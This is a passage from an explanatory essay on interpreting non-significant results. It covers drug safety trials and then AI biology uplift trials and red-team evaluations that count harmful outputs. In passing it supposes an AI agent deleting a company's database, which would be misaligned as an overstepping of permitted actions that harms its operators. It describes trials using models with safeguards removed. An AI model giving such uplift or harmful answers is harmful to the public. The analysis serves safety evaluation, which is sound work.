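| Serious stomach and bowel events, celecoxib against naproxen | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.93) | 0.45 (0.33 to 0.63) |

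Celecoxib passed easily and would have met the original limit too. Dilution alone probably doesn't explain why it passed. Patients took their drugs for about 60% of the follow-up, so an upper bound of 1.13 for all patients corresponds to roughly 1.22 during treatment, still below 1.33.

The last row shows how much dilution can matter. Patients taking celecoxib had 55% fewer serious stomach and bowel events than those taking naproxen. Among all patients, including those who had stopped treatment, the reduction was only 29%. Dilution may not explain the whole gap, since the on-treatment analysis covered up to 43 months and the other only 30. But it could have made a real cardiovascular harm look smaller in the same way.

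On-treatment analysis can also mislead. Patients who keep taking a drug differ from those who stop, so random assignment no longer keeps the groups alike. If celecoxib made some people feel unwell and they quit, the analysis would not count a heart attack two months later. Nissen describes the two analyses as complementary, and their agreement is reassuring.

Neither analysis includes events that occurred after patients left the trial. About 35 more of these events on celecoxib than on naproxen would have made celecoxib fail the safety margin. Roughly 2,200 patients left the celecoxib group, and at the trial's overall event rate they would have had about 50 events even if they had all left on the first day. Only a large imbalance between the groups would therefore have changed the result, although patients who leave may be at higher risk than those who stay.

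Ibuprofen's result is less convincing. It only just met the looser on-treatment limit of 1.40 and would have failed the original limit of 1.33. Nonfatal heart attacks were also 39% more common on ibuprofen than on naproxen (interval for the ratio, 1.01 to 1.91). The investigators did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so this difference may be due to chance, but meeting the 1.40 limit does little to rule out a real increase.

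PRECISION also did not show that celecoxib is harmless. It had no placebo group, so it could not rule out that all three drugs raise cardiovascular risk by similar amounts. Most patients could take no more than 200 mg of celecoxib a day, and an earlier trial had found more cardiovascular events at 800 mg. The investigators say their results offer no reassurance about high doses.

### How much extra harm is acceptable?

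Past trials limit how large a margin investigators can use to show that a new drug works. If an older drug prevents ten deaths per 1,000 patients compared with placebo, a new drug that prevents ten fewer may prevent none, so the margin has to be smaller than ten.

A margin for harm has no such ceiling, because patients would prefer no extra harm. Someone has to decide how much is tolerable. The FDA's main guidance on these trials, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), gives no recommendations for using them to evaluate safety. The European draft covers safety but advises only that the margin should have a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk.

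Regulators have accepted different margins for similar cardiovascular events: 1.3 for diabetes drugs, 1.33 for celecoxib, 1.4 for two obesity drugs and 1.8 for tofacitinib. Before the FDA wrote its diabetes rule, most of its advisers thought a margin between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable, according to FDA (2018). A margin of 1.2 requires about 1,260 events by the formula given earlier, more than three times the roughly 370 required for a margin of 1.4.

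A relative margin also allows very different amounts of harm in different patients. Suppose that a drug raises cardiovascular risk by 30%:

| Patients | Events a year without the drug | Extra events a year | Patients treated for a year per extra event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2 per 1,000 | 0.6 per 1,000 | 1,667 |
| High risk | 40 per 1,000 | 12 per 1,000 | 83 |

If a million people in each group took the drug for a year, it would cause 600 extra events in the low-risk group and 12,000 in the high-risk group. Few people would consider these equally acceptable, unless the high-risk patients also gained much more from the drug.

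Regulators could instead limit the number of extra events, for example to 3 per 1,000 patients a year. For the low-risk patients, that would allow a relative risk of up to 2.5. The limit would be hardest to test in the high-risk patients, whom the drug could harm most, because it would allow a relative risk of only 1.075, and a trial would need about 8,000 events to rule out a larger increase.

This puts pressure on companies to choose a margin they can afford to test. For trials of effectiveness, the European Medicines Agency calls it bad practice to set an arbitrary margin just because a feasible trial can meet it, and recommends admitting that the trial cannot provide the evidence. The same advice makes sense for harms. If a company can only afford a trial large enough to rule out a doubling of risk, it should not present that result as proof of acceptable safety unless a doubling would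 be acceptable.

### Lorcaserin and cancer

Lorcaserin, sold as Belviq, is a weight-loss drug that the FDA approved in 2012 on condition that the manufacturer run a cardiovascular safety trial. The trial followed 12,000 patients for a median of three years and three months. The hazard ratio for major cardiovascular events was 1.005, with a confidence interval from 0.842 to 1.198, so lorcaserin met its safety margin of 1.4.

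In the same trial, 462 patients on lorcaserin (7.7%) and 423 on placebo (7.1%) developed cancer, which is one extra patient with cancer for every 470 treated for a year (FDA, 2020). In February 2020, the FDA asked the manufacturer, Eisai, to withdraw the drug, and Eisai agreed.

The cancer difference was not statistically significant, with a relative risk of 1.09, an interval from about 0.96 to 1.24 and a p value of about 0.17. According to *Obesity, diabetes, and cancer*, the trial's investigators originally reported no imbalance in tumors. They would have needed about 30,000 patients per group, five times as many as they had, for 80% power to detect a rise in cancer from 7.1% to 7.7%.

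Lorcaserin would have met a margin of 1.3 for cancer if the FDA had set one. But cancer was common among these patients, so even a 9% relative increase would mean many extra cases.

The evidence that lorcaserin causes cancer is fairly weak. The cancer totals are at most about 2.5 times as probable if the drug raises risk, by any amount, as they are if it has no effect. The FDA also noted that the groups looked alike in the first months and then diverged as treatment continued, as one would expect if the drug slowly caused or accelerated cancer. But several types of cancer contributed to the difference, and nobody had predicted those types.

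The withdrawal is easier to defend as a judgment about risk and benefit than as a finding that the drug causes cancer. Cancer is serious, the trial had found no reduction in cardiovascular events to offset a possible cancer risk, and patients had other ways to lose weight. The cardiovascular margin addressed none of these points. Similarly, the margin for diabetes drugs did not cover the heart failure found with saxagliptin.

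A trial can also pass its margin but miss an increase in one kind of event, because the outcome the margin covers usually combines several kinds. In PRECISION, cardiovascular deaths were less common on celecoxib than on naproxen, but nonfatal heart attacks were slightly more common, with a hazard ratio of 1.14 and an interval from 0.82 to 1.59. Heart attacks were the main concern after rofecoxib, and the trial did not rule out a 33% increase in heart attacks alone.

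### Naltrexone-bupropion and the early result

Some rules, such as the 2008 diabetes rule, require a company to meet a loose safety margin before approval and a stricter one afterward. The company may then be tempted to treat passing the first margin as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

Naltrexone-bupropion, sold as Contrave, is another weight-loss drug. Earlier trials had found small increases in blood pressure and heart rate, so the FDA required a cardiovascular safety trial, LIGHT. To win approval, the manufacturer, Orexigen, had to rule out a hazard ratio of 2.0 after about 87 events. It then had to rule out 1.4 after 378. Orexigen agreed with the FDA to keep the early result confidential until the trial ended.

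According to MDedge's *No LIGHT shed on CV safety of naltrexone-bupropion*, Orexigen published the early result in a patent in March 2015, while the trial was still running, and claimed that the drug reduced cardiovascular risk by 41%. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) gives the full counts. The second row of the table is the final totals minus the early events, and the intervals in the last two rows are approximate.

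| Part of the trial | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Relative risk or hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the early analysis | 35 | 59 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.90) |
| After the early analysis | 84 | 65 | 1.29 (0.93 to 1.78) |
| Whole trial | 119 | 124 | 0.95 (0.74 to 1.22) |

The early result was meant only to exclude a doubling of risk, and it did. But the 41% reduction was based on 94 events and disappeared as more were recorded. In the later data, events were more common on the drug, and the confidence interval excludes a reduction close to 41%.

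The academics leading the trial concluded that the release had compromised it and recommended stopping it, and the companies agreed. The trial had recorded 243 of its 378 planned events. The upper bound for the whole trial is below 1.4, but Nissen and colleagues did not count this as a pass because their plan didn't allow them to stop early for non-inferiority. They concluded that the drug's cardiovascular safety remained uncertain and called for a new trial.

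Measured harm can also be diluted when patients stop taking the drug. Only 37.5% of patients assigned to the drug were still taking it after a year, and 27% after two. Patients in that group spent roughly 40% of the follow-up on the drug, so a 50% increase in risk during treatment would have appeared as a 20% increase.

Much of this was deliberate. At week 16, the investigators took patients off treatment who had lost less than 2% of their weight, or whose blood pressure had risen by at least 10 points and stayed high. This was sensible care because it spared patients a drug that was not helping or might be hurting them, but it means the trial provides little evidence about people who keep taking the drug despite a rise in blood pressure.

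In an editorial quoted in AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, Sharfstein and Psaty called approval based on early safety data "a carefully drawn compromise, not an entitlement." They warned that repeated breaches of confidentiality might force the FDA to require full safety trials before approval.

### Why the FDA dropped its rule for diabetes drugs

By October 2018, companies had enrolled about 87,000 patients in the nine large diabetes trials described earlier. The FDA asked its advisory committee whether every new diabetes drug still needed such a trial, even if earlier studies had shown no sign of cardiovascular risk. Committee members favored basing further trials on warning signs specific to each drug.

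In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 rule and issued a draft guidance, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). It explained that none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of ischemic events (those caused by reduced blood flow, such as heart attacks and most strokes), and that some had found a reduction.

The draft has no fixed margin. Instead, it sets minimum numbers for the late-stage trials that a company submits for approval:

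- 4,000 patient-years on the new drug
- 1,500 patients who take it for at least a year, and 500 for at least two years
- 500 patients with moderate or severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over the age of 65, with at least 1,200 different patients across these three groups

Companies should still have cardiovascular events independently classified, and the FDA may ask for enough events to rule out a particular risk when there is a specific concern. As of May 2026, the FDA still listed the document as a draft, not for implementation, so the old rule had been gone for six years without a final replacement.

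The new minimum of 1,500 patients for a year is far above the international guideline's 100 and matches the top of the range that Duijnhoven and colleagues proposed. Requiring older and sicker patients also addresses one of Stegenga's main complaints about drug trials. The money saved on cardiovascular trials could pay for research on harms that are more likely to exist. Mezher (2020) reports in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* that Lisa Yanoff, the FDA official in charge of diabetes drugs, said the earlier trials had reassured millions of patients and the new approach would provide broader safety information.

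But the new minimums provide much less evidence about heart attacks and strokes. The table assumes that the comparison group also contributes 4,000 patient-years. The last column uses the 43% increase that caused concern about rosiglitazone.

| Events a year without the drug | Total events if the drug has no effect | Upper bound if they split evenly | Chance of a significant result if the drug raises risk by 43% |
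|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 1.86 | 23% |
| 1% | 80 | 1.55 | 41% |
| 3% | 240 | 1.29 | 85% |

Waiting for a warning sign works well only if early trials of a harmful drug would probably produce one. There was a clear sign for muraglitazar, the experimental drug that the FDA never approved. Death, heart attack or stroke affected 35 of 2,374 patients taking it and 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups, a relative risk of 2.23. A smaller increase could easily go unnoticed in trials without many high-risk patients, and the lack of a warning sign would then be another non-significant result from an underpowered comparison.

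The FDA's main reason is also weaker than it sounds. The calculation behind the rule of three applies to drugs as well as patients. If none of nine drugs raises cardiovascular risk by 30% or more, the upper bound on the share of such drugs that do is about 28%. This bound assumes the nine are independent, but they come from only three classes, and drugs within a class tend to have similar effects. The FDA's old rule may also have led companies to abandon risky drugs before starting a large trial, which would make diabetes drugs look safer in the completed trials than they would be without the rule.

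Dropping the rule could also leave some benefits undiscovered. Mezher notes that, after trials run under the rule, the FDA approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death. Companies now have a commercial reason to look for such benefits, but only in drugs they expect to succeed. A company with a drug that lowers blood sugar but might slightly harm the heart has little reason to run a large trial unless a regulator requires it.

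The case for dropping the rule is strongest for a new drug in a class whose other drugs have already done well in large trials. It is much weaker for the first drug of a new class, because nine good results in other classes are weak evidence about it.

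## What do trials that find no significant AI uplift show?

Some governments and AI developers worry that AI systems could help people without scientific training make biological weapons. Researchers measure that help in uplift trials, which work much like drug trials. Some participants do a task with AI and others do it without, and uplift is how much better the AI group does. People can misread "no significant uplift" in the same way as "no significant difference in adverse events." In the largest hands-on trial so far, novices in a biology laboratory were no more successful with AI than without it. But only nine of them succeeded, so the results are compatible with AI more than doubling their chances of success or cutting them by three-quarters.

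### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran this trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials.

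Investigators randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI before the assignment. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative risk of success was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A one-sided test for an improvement gave a p value of 0.76.

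The investigators had expected far more people to succeed. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, at which 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. Forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%, which were also too high. As in the gabapentin trials, the actual base rate was much lower than the rate used in the power calculation. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, a rate more than two and a half times as high.

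Hong and colleagues call their trial underpowered. Using the completion rate they observed without AI, they estimate that it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. They chose these effect sizes instead of using the observed effect, which avoids the circularity of observed power. The estimates may still be too high, because the exact test they used has less power than the usual approximate formula gives when successes are this rare.

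The trial was designed to detect a rise in the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is a relative risk of 2.15. That is well inside the trial's interval for the relative risk, so the trial did not rule out a relative increase of that size. It did rule out the planned rise of 22 percentage points, because the interval for the difference runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. The completion rate with AI was probably no higher than 13%. The trial is therefore good evidence that few novices could finish these tasks in eight weeks with mid-2025 AI, but weak evidence about how much the AI changed their chances.

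### Results for individual tasks

Participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, one of the core tasks, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). That result is significant, but leaving out people who missed sessions could make the two groups less comparable than random assignment made them. The investigators also did not correct for testing several tasks.

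Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them, more people succeeded with AI than without it. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people attempted all the steps, and anyone who reached a late step had already completed the earlier ones. A few unusually able people in one group could put it ahead at many steps.

Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the main result only by coincidence. Under the model, the probability that AI helps is about 86%.

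This estimate is more precise because it draws on many more successes. But the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and in the model, results on one task influence the estimate for another. As with the model that groups adverse events by body system, this can mislead if the tasks differ. For example, AI might help people grow cells without helping them at the step where most of them fail. On molecular cloning, another core task, 16% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 18% of the group without it.

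The figure of 1.42 also doesn't estimate how much AI helps someone complete the whole sequence. If AI multiplied success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple. The model's estimate for the actual core sequence was much lower than that, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### How many people would it take to rule out a doubling?

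A trial meant to reassure people about AI could use a non-inferiority margin, as the drug safety trials did, but with a limit on uplift instead of harm. Suppose the limit is a doubling of the success rate, AI actually has no effect, and a proportion p of people succeed in each group. With n people per group, the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is √[2(1 − p)/(pn)]. To have 80% power with a 95% interval (a one-sided cut-off of 0.025), the logarithm of 2 must equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. This gives:

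n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − p) / [p × (ln 2)²]

If 6.6% of people succeed, the trial would need about 460 people per group, or 920 in all, six times as many as Active Site recruited. With 76 per group, it had only about a 20% chance of ruling out a doubling even if the AI was useless.

The next table shows the number needed for other limits and how strongly the actual result, 4 successes against 5, favors no effect over an increase of each size.

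| Increase in success with AI | Likelihood ratio for no effect over this increase | People per group needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 1,350 |
| 2 times | 2.6 | 460 |
| 3 times | 7 | 185 |
| 5 times | Nearly 40 | 85 |

The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold increase but provides little evidence for or against a doubling. These sample sizes assume that AI has no effect. If AI actually multiplied success by 1.42, investigators would need about 1,600 people per group to show that AI did not double success.

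Easier tasks would reduce the number of participants needed. If 18.8% of people had succeeded without AI, as planned, about 140 per group would have been enough to rule out a doubling of that rate with AI. Investigators could also give participants more time. But if the tasks were too easy, the trial would be less relevant to the danger it is meant to measure.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post by Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial of 920 people would cost about $11 million, but it would probably cost less because Righetti says most of the costs are fixed. Righetti thinks the main obstacle to more trials is finding people who can run them well.

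AI also changes much faster than drugs. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti proposes running such trials every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies can run on each model. Six trials the size of Active Site's would together have about 460 people per group, but at that pace the first and last would be two and a half years apart. The combined result would average over several generations of AI, most of them obsolete.

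Investigators would also have to agree on a limit for acceptable uplift. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift for novices would be meaningful. One reference point is the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which the surveyed forecasters thought that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. If even a doubling of novices' success would be unacceptable, a trial that can rule out only a fivefold increase is far too small.

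### How people have interpreted the trial

Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. The abstract gives the two completion rates and the p value for the main outcome, but not the confidence interval. The conclusion is fair if "substantially" means by the 22 percentage points in the original plan, but too strong if a doubling would count as substantial.

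Active Site is more careful in its plain-language summary, which describes the result as giving "some confidence" that there was no large effect and explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the outcome. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the relative risk from 0.79 to 1.18.

Righetti reports that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk "somewhat." This is reasonable, since someone who thought a doubling and no effect equally likely before the trial should now put the probability of a doubling at about 28%. People who had expected a quarter of AI-assisted novices to succeed also learned that the real figure was much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents' estimates of biological risk fell within a narrower range after they saw the results and one another's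 forecasts.

The trial can't support the further conclusion, drawn by some people, that any uplift for novices is too small to be dangerous. It did not rule out a doubling, and nobody has established that a doubling would be harmless. Seven extra successes for every 100 people, roughly the upper bound, might be tolerable if hardly anyone ever tried to make a virus, but not if thousands did.

The trial's conditions also differed from those of a real attempt, in ways that could bias the result in either direction. A real attempt would be harder, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they completed the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But a determined person could work for longer than 156 hours and learn to use AI better. About 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the models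 diagnose a problem. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

An average can also hide differences between people. Misuse concerns are mostly about a few capable and persistent individuals, whereas the trial measured the effect on a typical novice. Hong and colleagues found no groups that benefited more from AI, but they could test this only for cell culture because too few people completed the harder tasks.

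### Would newer models help more?

The trial tested mid-2025 AI, and participants may have failed partly because the models gave them bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, studied participants' conversations with the models and reconstructed what the participants had done. They focused on one core task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the hands-on work. A chatbot should be able to help with that choice.

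The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 people completed the task, so lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 people had, in their last attempt, used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the original 21% (12 of 56).

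Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes they found and cope better with poorly written questions. They think later trials could find more uplift. This is plausible, but better advice does not guarantee better results. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in other ways, so 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with the same advice.

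No team appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of newer models, so the 2025 result provides little reassurance about the systems people use now, even if mid-2025 AI gave novices no help.

### The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024

Disputes over non-significant uplift began with two studies of planning and information gathering, neither of which involved laboratory work. In the first, the research organization RAND recruited 15 three-person teams to plan biological attacks. For each of four scenarios, one team had access to one chatbot and another team had access to a different one (Walsh, 2024, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Experts scored the plans, and RAND found no significant difference between teams with and without AI.

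According to Walsh, RAND concluded that AI models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh considers this an overstatement because the study tested only planning. The study also had far too few teams to support that conclusion. Suppose a study compares four teams that have a chatbot with four that don't, using a test that ranks their scores. If every chatbot team beats every other team, the p value is 0.03. If just one chatbot team ranks one place below the best team without a chatbot, the p value rises to 0.06, which is no longer significant.

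Some of RAND's teams also struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features. Partway through the study, RAND added a team with extensive experience of AI models, and it scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. Its members were also good at interpreting academic papers, so the AI was not necessarily the reason. But the result suggests that the original teams' scores may understate what a skilled group could achieve.

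The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Each person answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Graders who did not know who had used AI scored the answers out of 10. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was significant.

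OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance cut-off by the number of tests. The researchers ran a separate test for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants. That could mean 50 tests, which would lower the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

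The correction made a small study even less able to detect uplift. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test at the usual 0.05 cut-off has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary). With a cut-off of 0.001, the difference has to be more than 1.1 standard deviations for the same power. Yet OpenAI wrote that false negatives may be much worse than false positives when assessing a model's risks.

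Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and needed no correction to answer it. This is a strong objection because, if the researchers had chosen total accuracy as their main outcome in advance, they could have tested it at the usual cut-off and treated the other results as supporting evidence. The test would be less convincing if they chose it after seeing the results.

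Marcus also read too much into some of the numbers. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, which Marcus called a possible fourfold increase. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. Marcus also argued that experts had only a 1 in 32 chance of doing better with GPT-4 on all five tasks by luck, the same as five coin tosses all landing heads. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results were not independent, just as the steps in the laboratory trial were not.

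OpenAI described the uplift from GPT-4 as mild at most and too small to be conclusive, but did not claim to have shown that there was none. It said that GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. The title of an online forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, simplified the non-significant increase to "no effect", although the post itself included the caveat that the study could not detect small effects.

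### Larger effects in written and computer tasks

A more recent study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large uplift using AI from the same period as the laboratory trial. Novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

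Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in accuracy. At a baseline accuracy of 5%, it corresponds to accuracy about 3.6 times as high (interval roughly 2.4 to 5.3).

Ten participants without a scientific background answered the study's written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did the coding problems, usually one each. The estimate for the ten novices is fairly precise, partly because each gave many answers, but ten people are a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general.

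On one of the eight problem sets, people with AI scored slightly lower on average (0.53) than people without it (0.58). Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI had less to add there because everyone had received the scientific paper containing the key information. On many of the other sets, AI models working alone outscored the novices using them, so the novices were evidently not using the models as effectively as they could. The same may have happened in the laboratory.

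The two 2026 studies are compatible. The laboratory trial's interval reaches 2.62, so it overlaps with the range from 2.4 to 5.3. The studies also measured different abilities, and AI could greatly improve someone's answers to written questions while doing little for their laboratory work. The computer study shows that AI can substantially help novices with biology problems, but not that this help is enough to let them make anything.

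Trials by AI companies have mostly been much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven companies to have run such a trial, though it does not count OpenAI's older GPT-4 study. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. With ten people per group, a trial has 80% power only if the true difference between the groups is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which means the average person with AI would outscore about 90% of the people without it.

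Small trials can still detect very large effects. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic describes two further trials, one on writing virology protocols and one on planning a biological catastrophe. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that document, participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the catastrophe-planning trial, no plan was both highly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

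The fall to 4.3 errors suggests that the newer model is more helpful. But people made more errors with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so differences of about one error may be due to chance or to who took part. Without confidence intervals for the averages, we can't judge how much the models differ.

People can also easily read too much into the lack of a complete protocol. If ten people use a model and none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate for people like them is still 26%. Safety decisions can depend heavily on results of this kind. In September 2026, MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialized experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The review found that this finding rested mostly on the model's failures in tests with human participants.

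## How much does an AI test with no harmful outputs prove?

Uplift trials take months and many participants, so AI companies also run quicker tests that need no participants. Testers send a model harmful requests, such as requests for help with a scam, and count the harmful answers. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often the model fails, as it does for a drug trial in which nobody has a particular side effect. The bound covers only requests like those in the test, and it doesn't rule out much rarer failures. Finding no harmful answers also can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the testers did too little to bring that ability out.

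### No harmful outputs in 520 prompts

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how high a model's failure rate could still be if it produced no harmful outputs on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. The exact form of the rule of three, 1 − 0.05^(1/520), gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

A model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts is well below that bound. It has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of passing a 520-prompt test with no harmful outputs.

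Kaur also calculates likelihood ratios, comparing each failure rate with half that rate because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. A clean result is about 14 times as probable at a failure rate of 1 in 200 as at 1 in 100, since (0.995/0.99)^520 ≈ 14.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio for half this rate over this rate | Prompts needed to cut the chance of a clean result to 5% |
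|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 14 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1.3 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1.03 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 | 300,000 |

Kaur concludes from figures like these that a few hundred prompts are enough to provide good evidence about harms that occur around once in 100 prompts, so critics are wrong to call such tests nearly worthless for those harms. Seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are large enough. Kaur also concludes that a clean result on even the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, is very weak evidence about a harm that occurs once in 10,000.

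Comparing each failure rate with half that rate is a demanding standard. If the comparison is instead with a model that never fails, finding no harmful outputs on 520 prompts favors that model by 186 to 1 over a failure rate of 1 in 100, but by only 1.05 to 1 over a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

The evidence from a single harmful output also depends on which rates are being compared. One harmful output in 520 prompts favors a rate of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 20,000 by nearly 2 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than no harmful outputs would give for the lower rate. But if the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result favors the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a model with the higher rate would produce about five harmful outputs.

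Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. If the failure rate were below about 1 in 72,000, even a test of that size with no harmful outputs could not favor the halved rate by 2 to 1. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests.

### Small failure rates and large numbers of uses

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. If people send a model a million harmful requests a day and it fails on 1 in 10,000, it gives 100 harmful answers a day. It would give about 5,700 a day if its failure rate were at the upper bound from a test of 520 prompts with no harmful outputs.

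An estimate of how many harmful outputs a model will produce in use should count only requests like those in the test. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day, but most of those queries have nothing to do with scams or weapons. Multiplying the failure rate on harmful requests by the total number of queries would greatly exaggerate the danger.

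The acceptable rate of harmful outputs depends on the harm. A company might tolerate 100 insulting answers a day, but not one set of working instructions for a biological weapon. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) are concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and could delete a company's database. If a billion people each gave an agent one task a day, a failure rate of one in a billion would mean about one such failure a day.

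Even a very large test can miss a rare failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If people then had 100 million conversations with the model, the failure would happen 10 times on average.

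### Related prompts

The figure of 0.57% is valid only if the 520 prompts are independent. Test designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. Such a test provides less information than one with the same number of independent prompts.

Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. Dividing the 520 prompts by 3.4 gives an effective sample of about 153. The upper bound rises from 0.57% to 1.9%, and a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts now has an 86% chance of passing.

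Kaur describes this as a rough correction, and here it seems to overstate the problem. Under the same assumptions, a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families, gives an upper bound of about 1.2% and a 77% chance of passing. By either method, a clean result on related prompts is weaker evidence than the simple calculation suggests.

Sampling several answers to each prompt causes similar confusion. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Each of the four prompts could have produced one to five harmful responses, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Kaur points out that the rate per response is the one that matters to users, and that readers can't work it out from the card.

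### Test prompts and real requests

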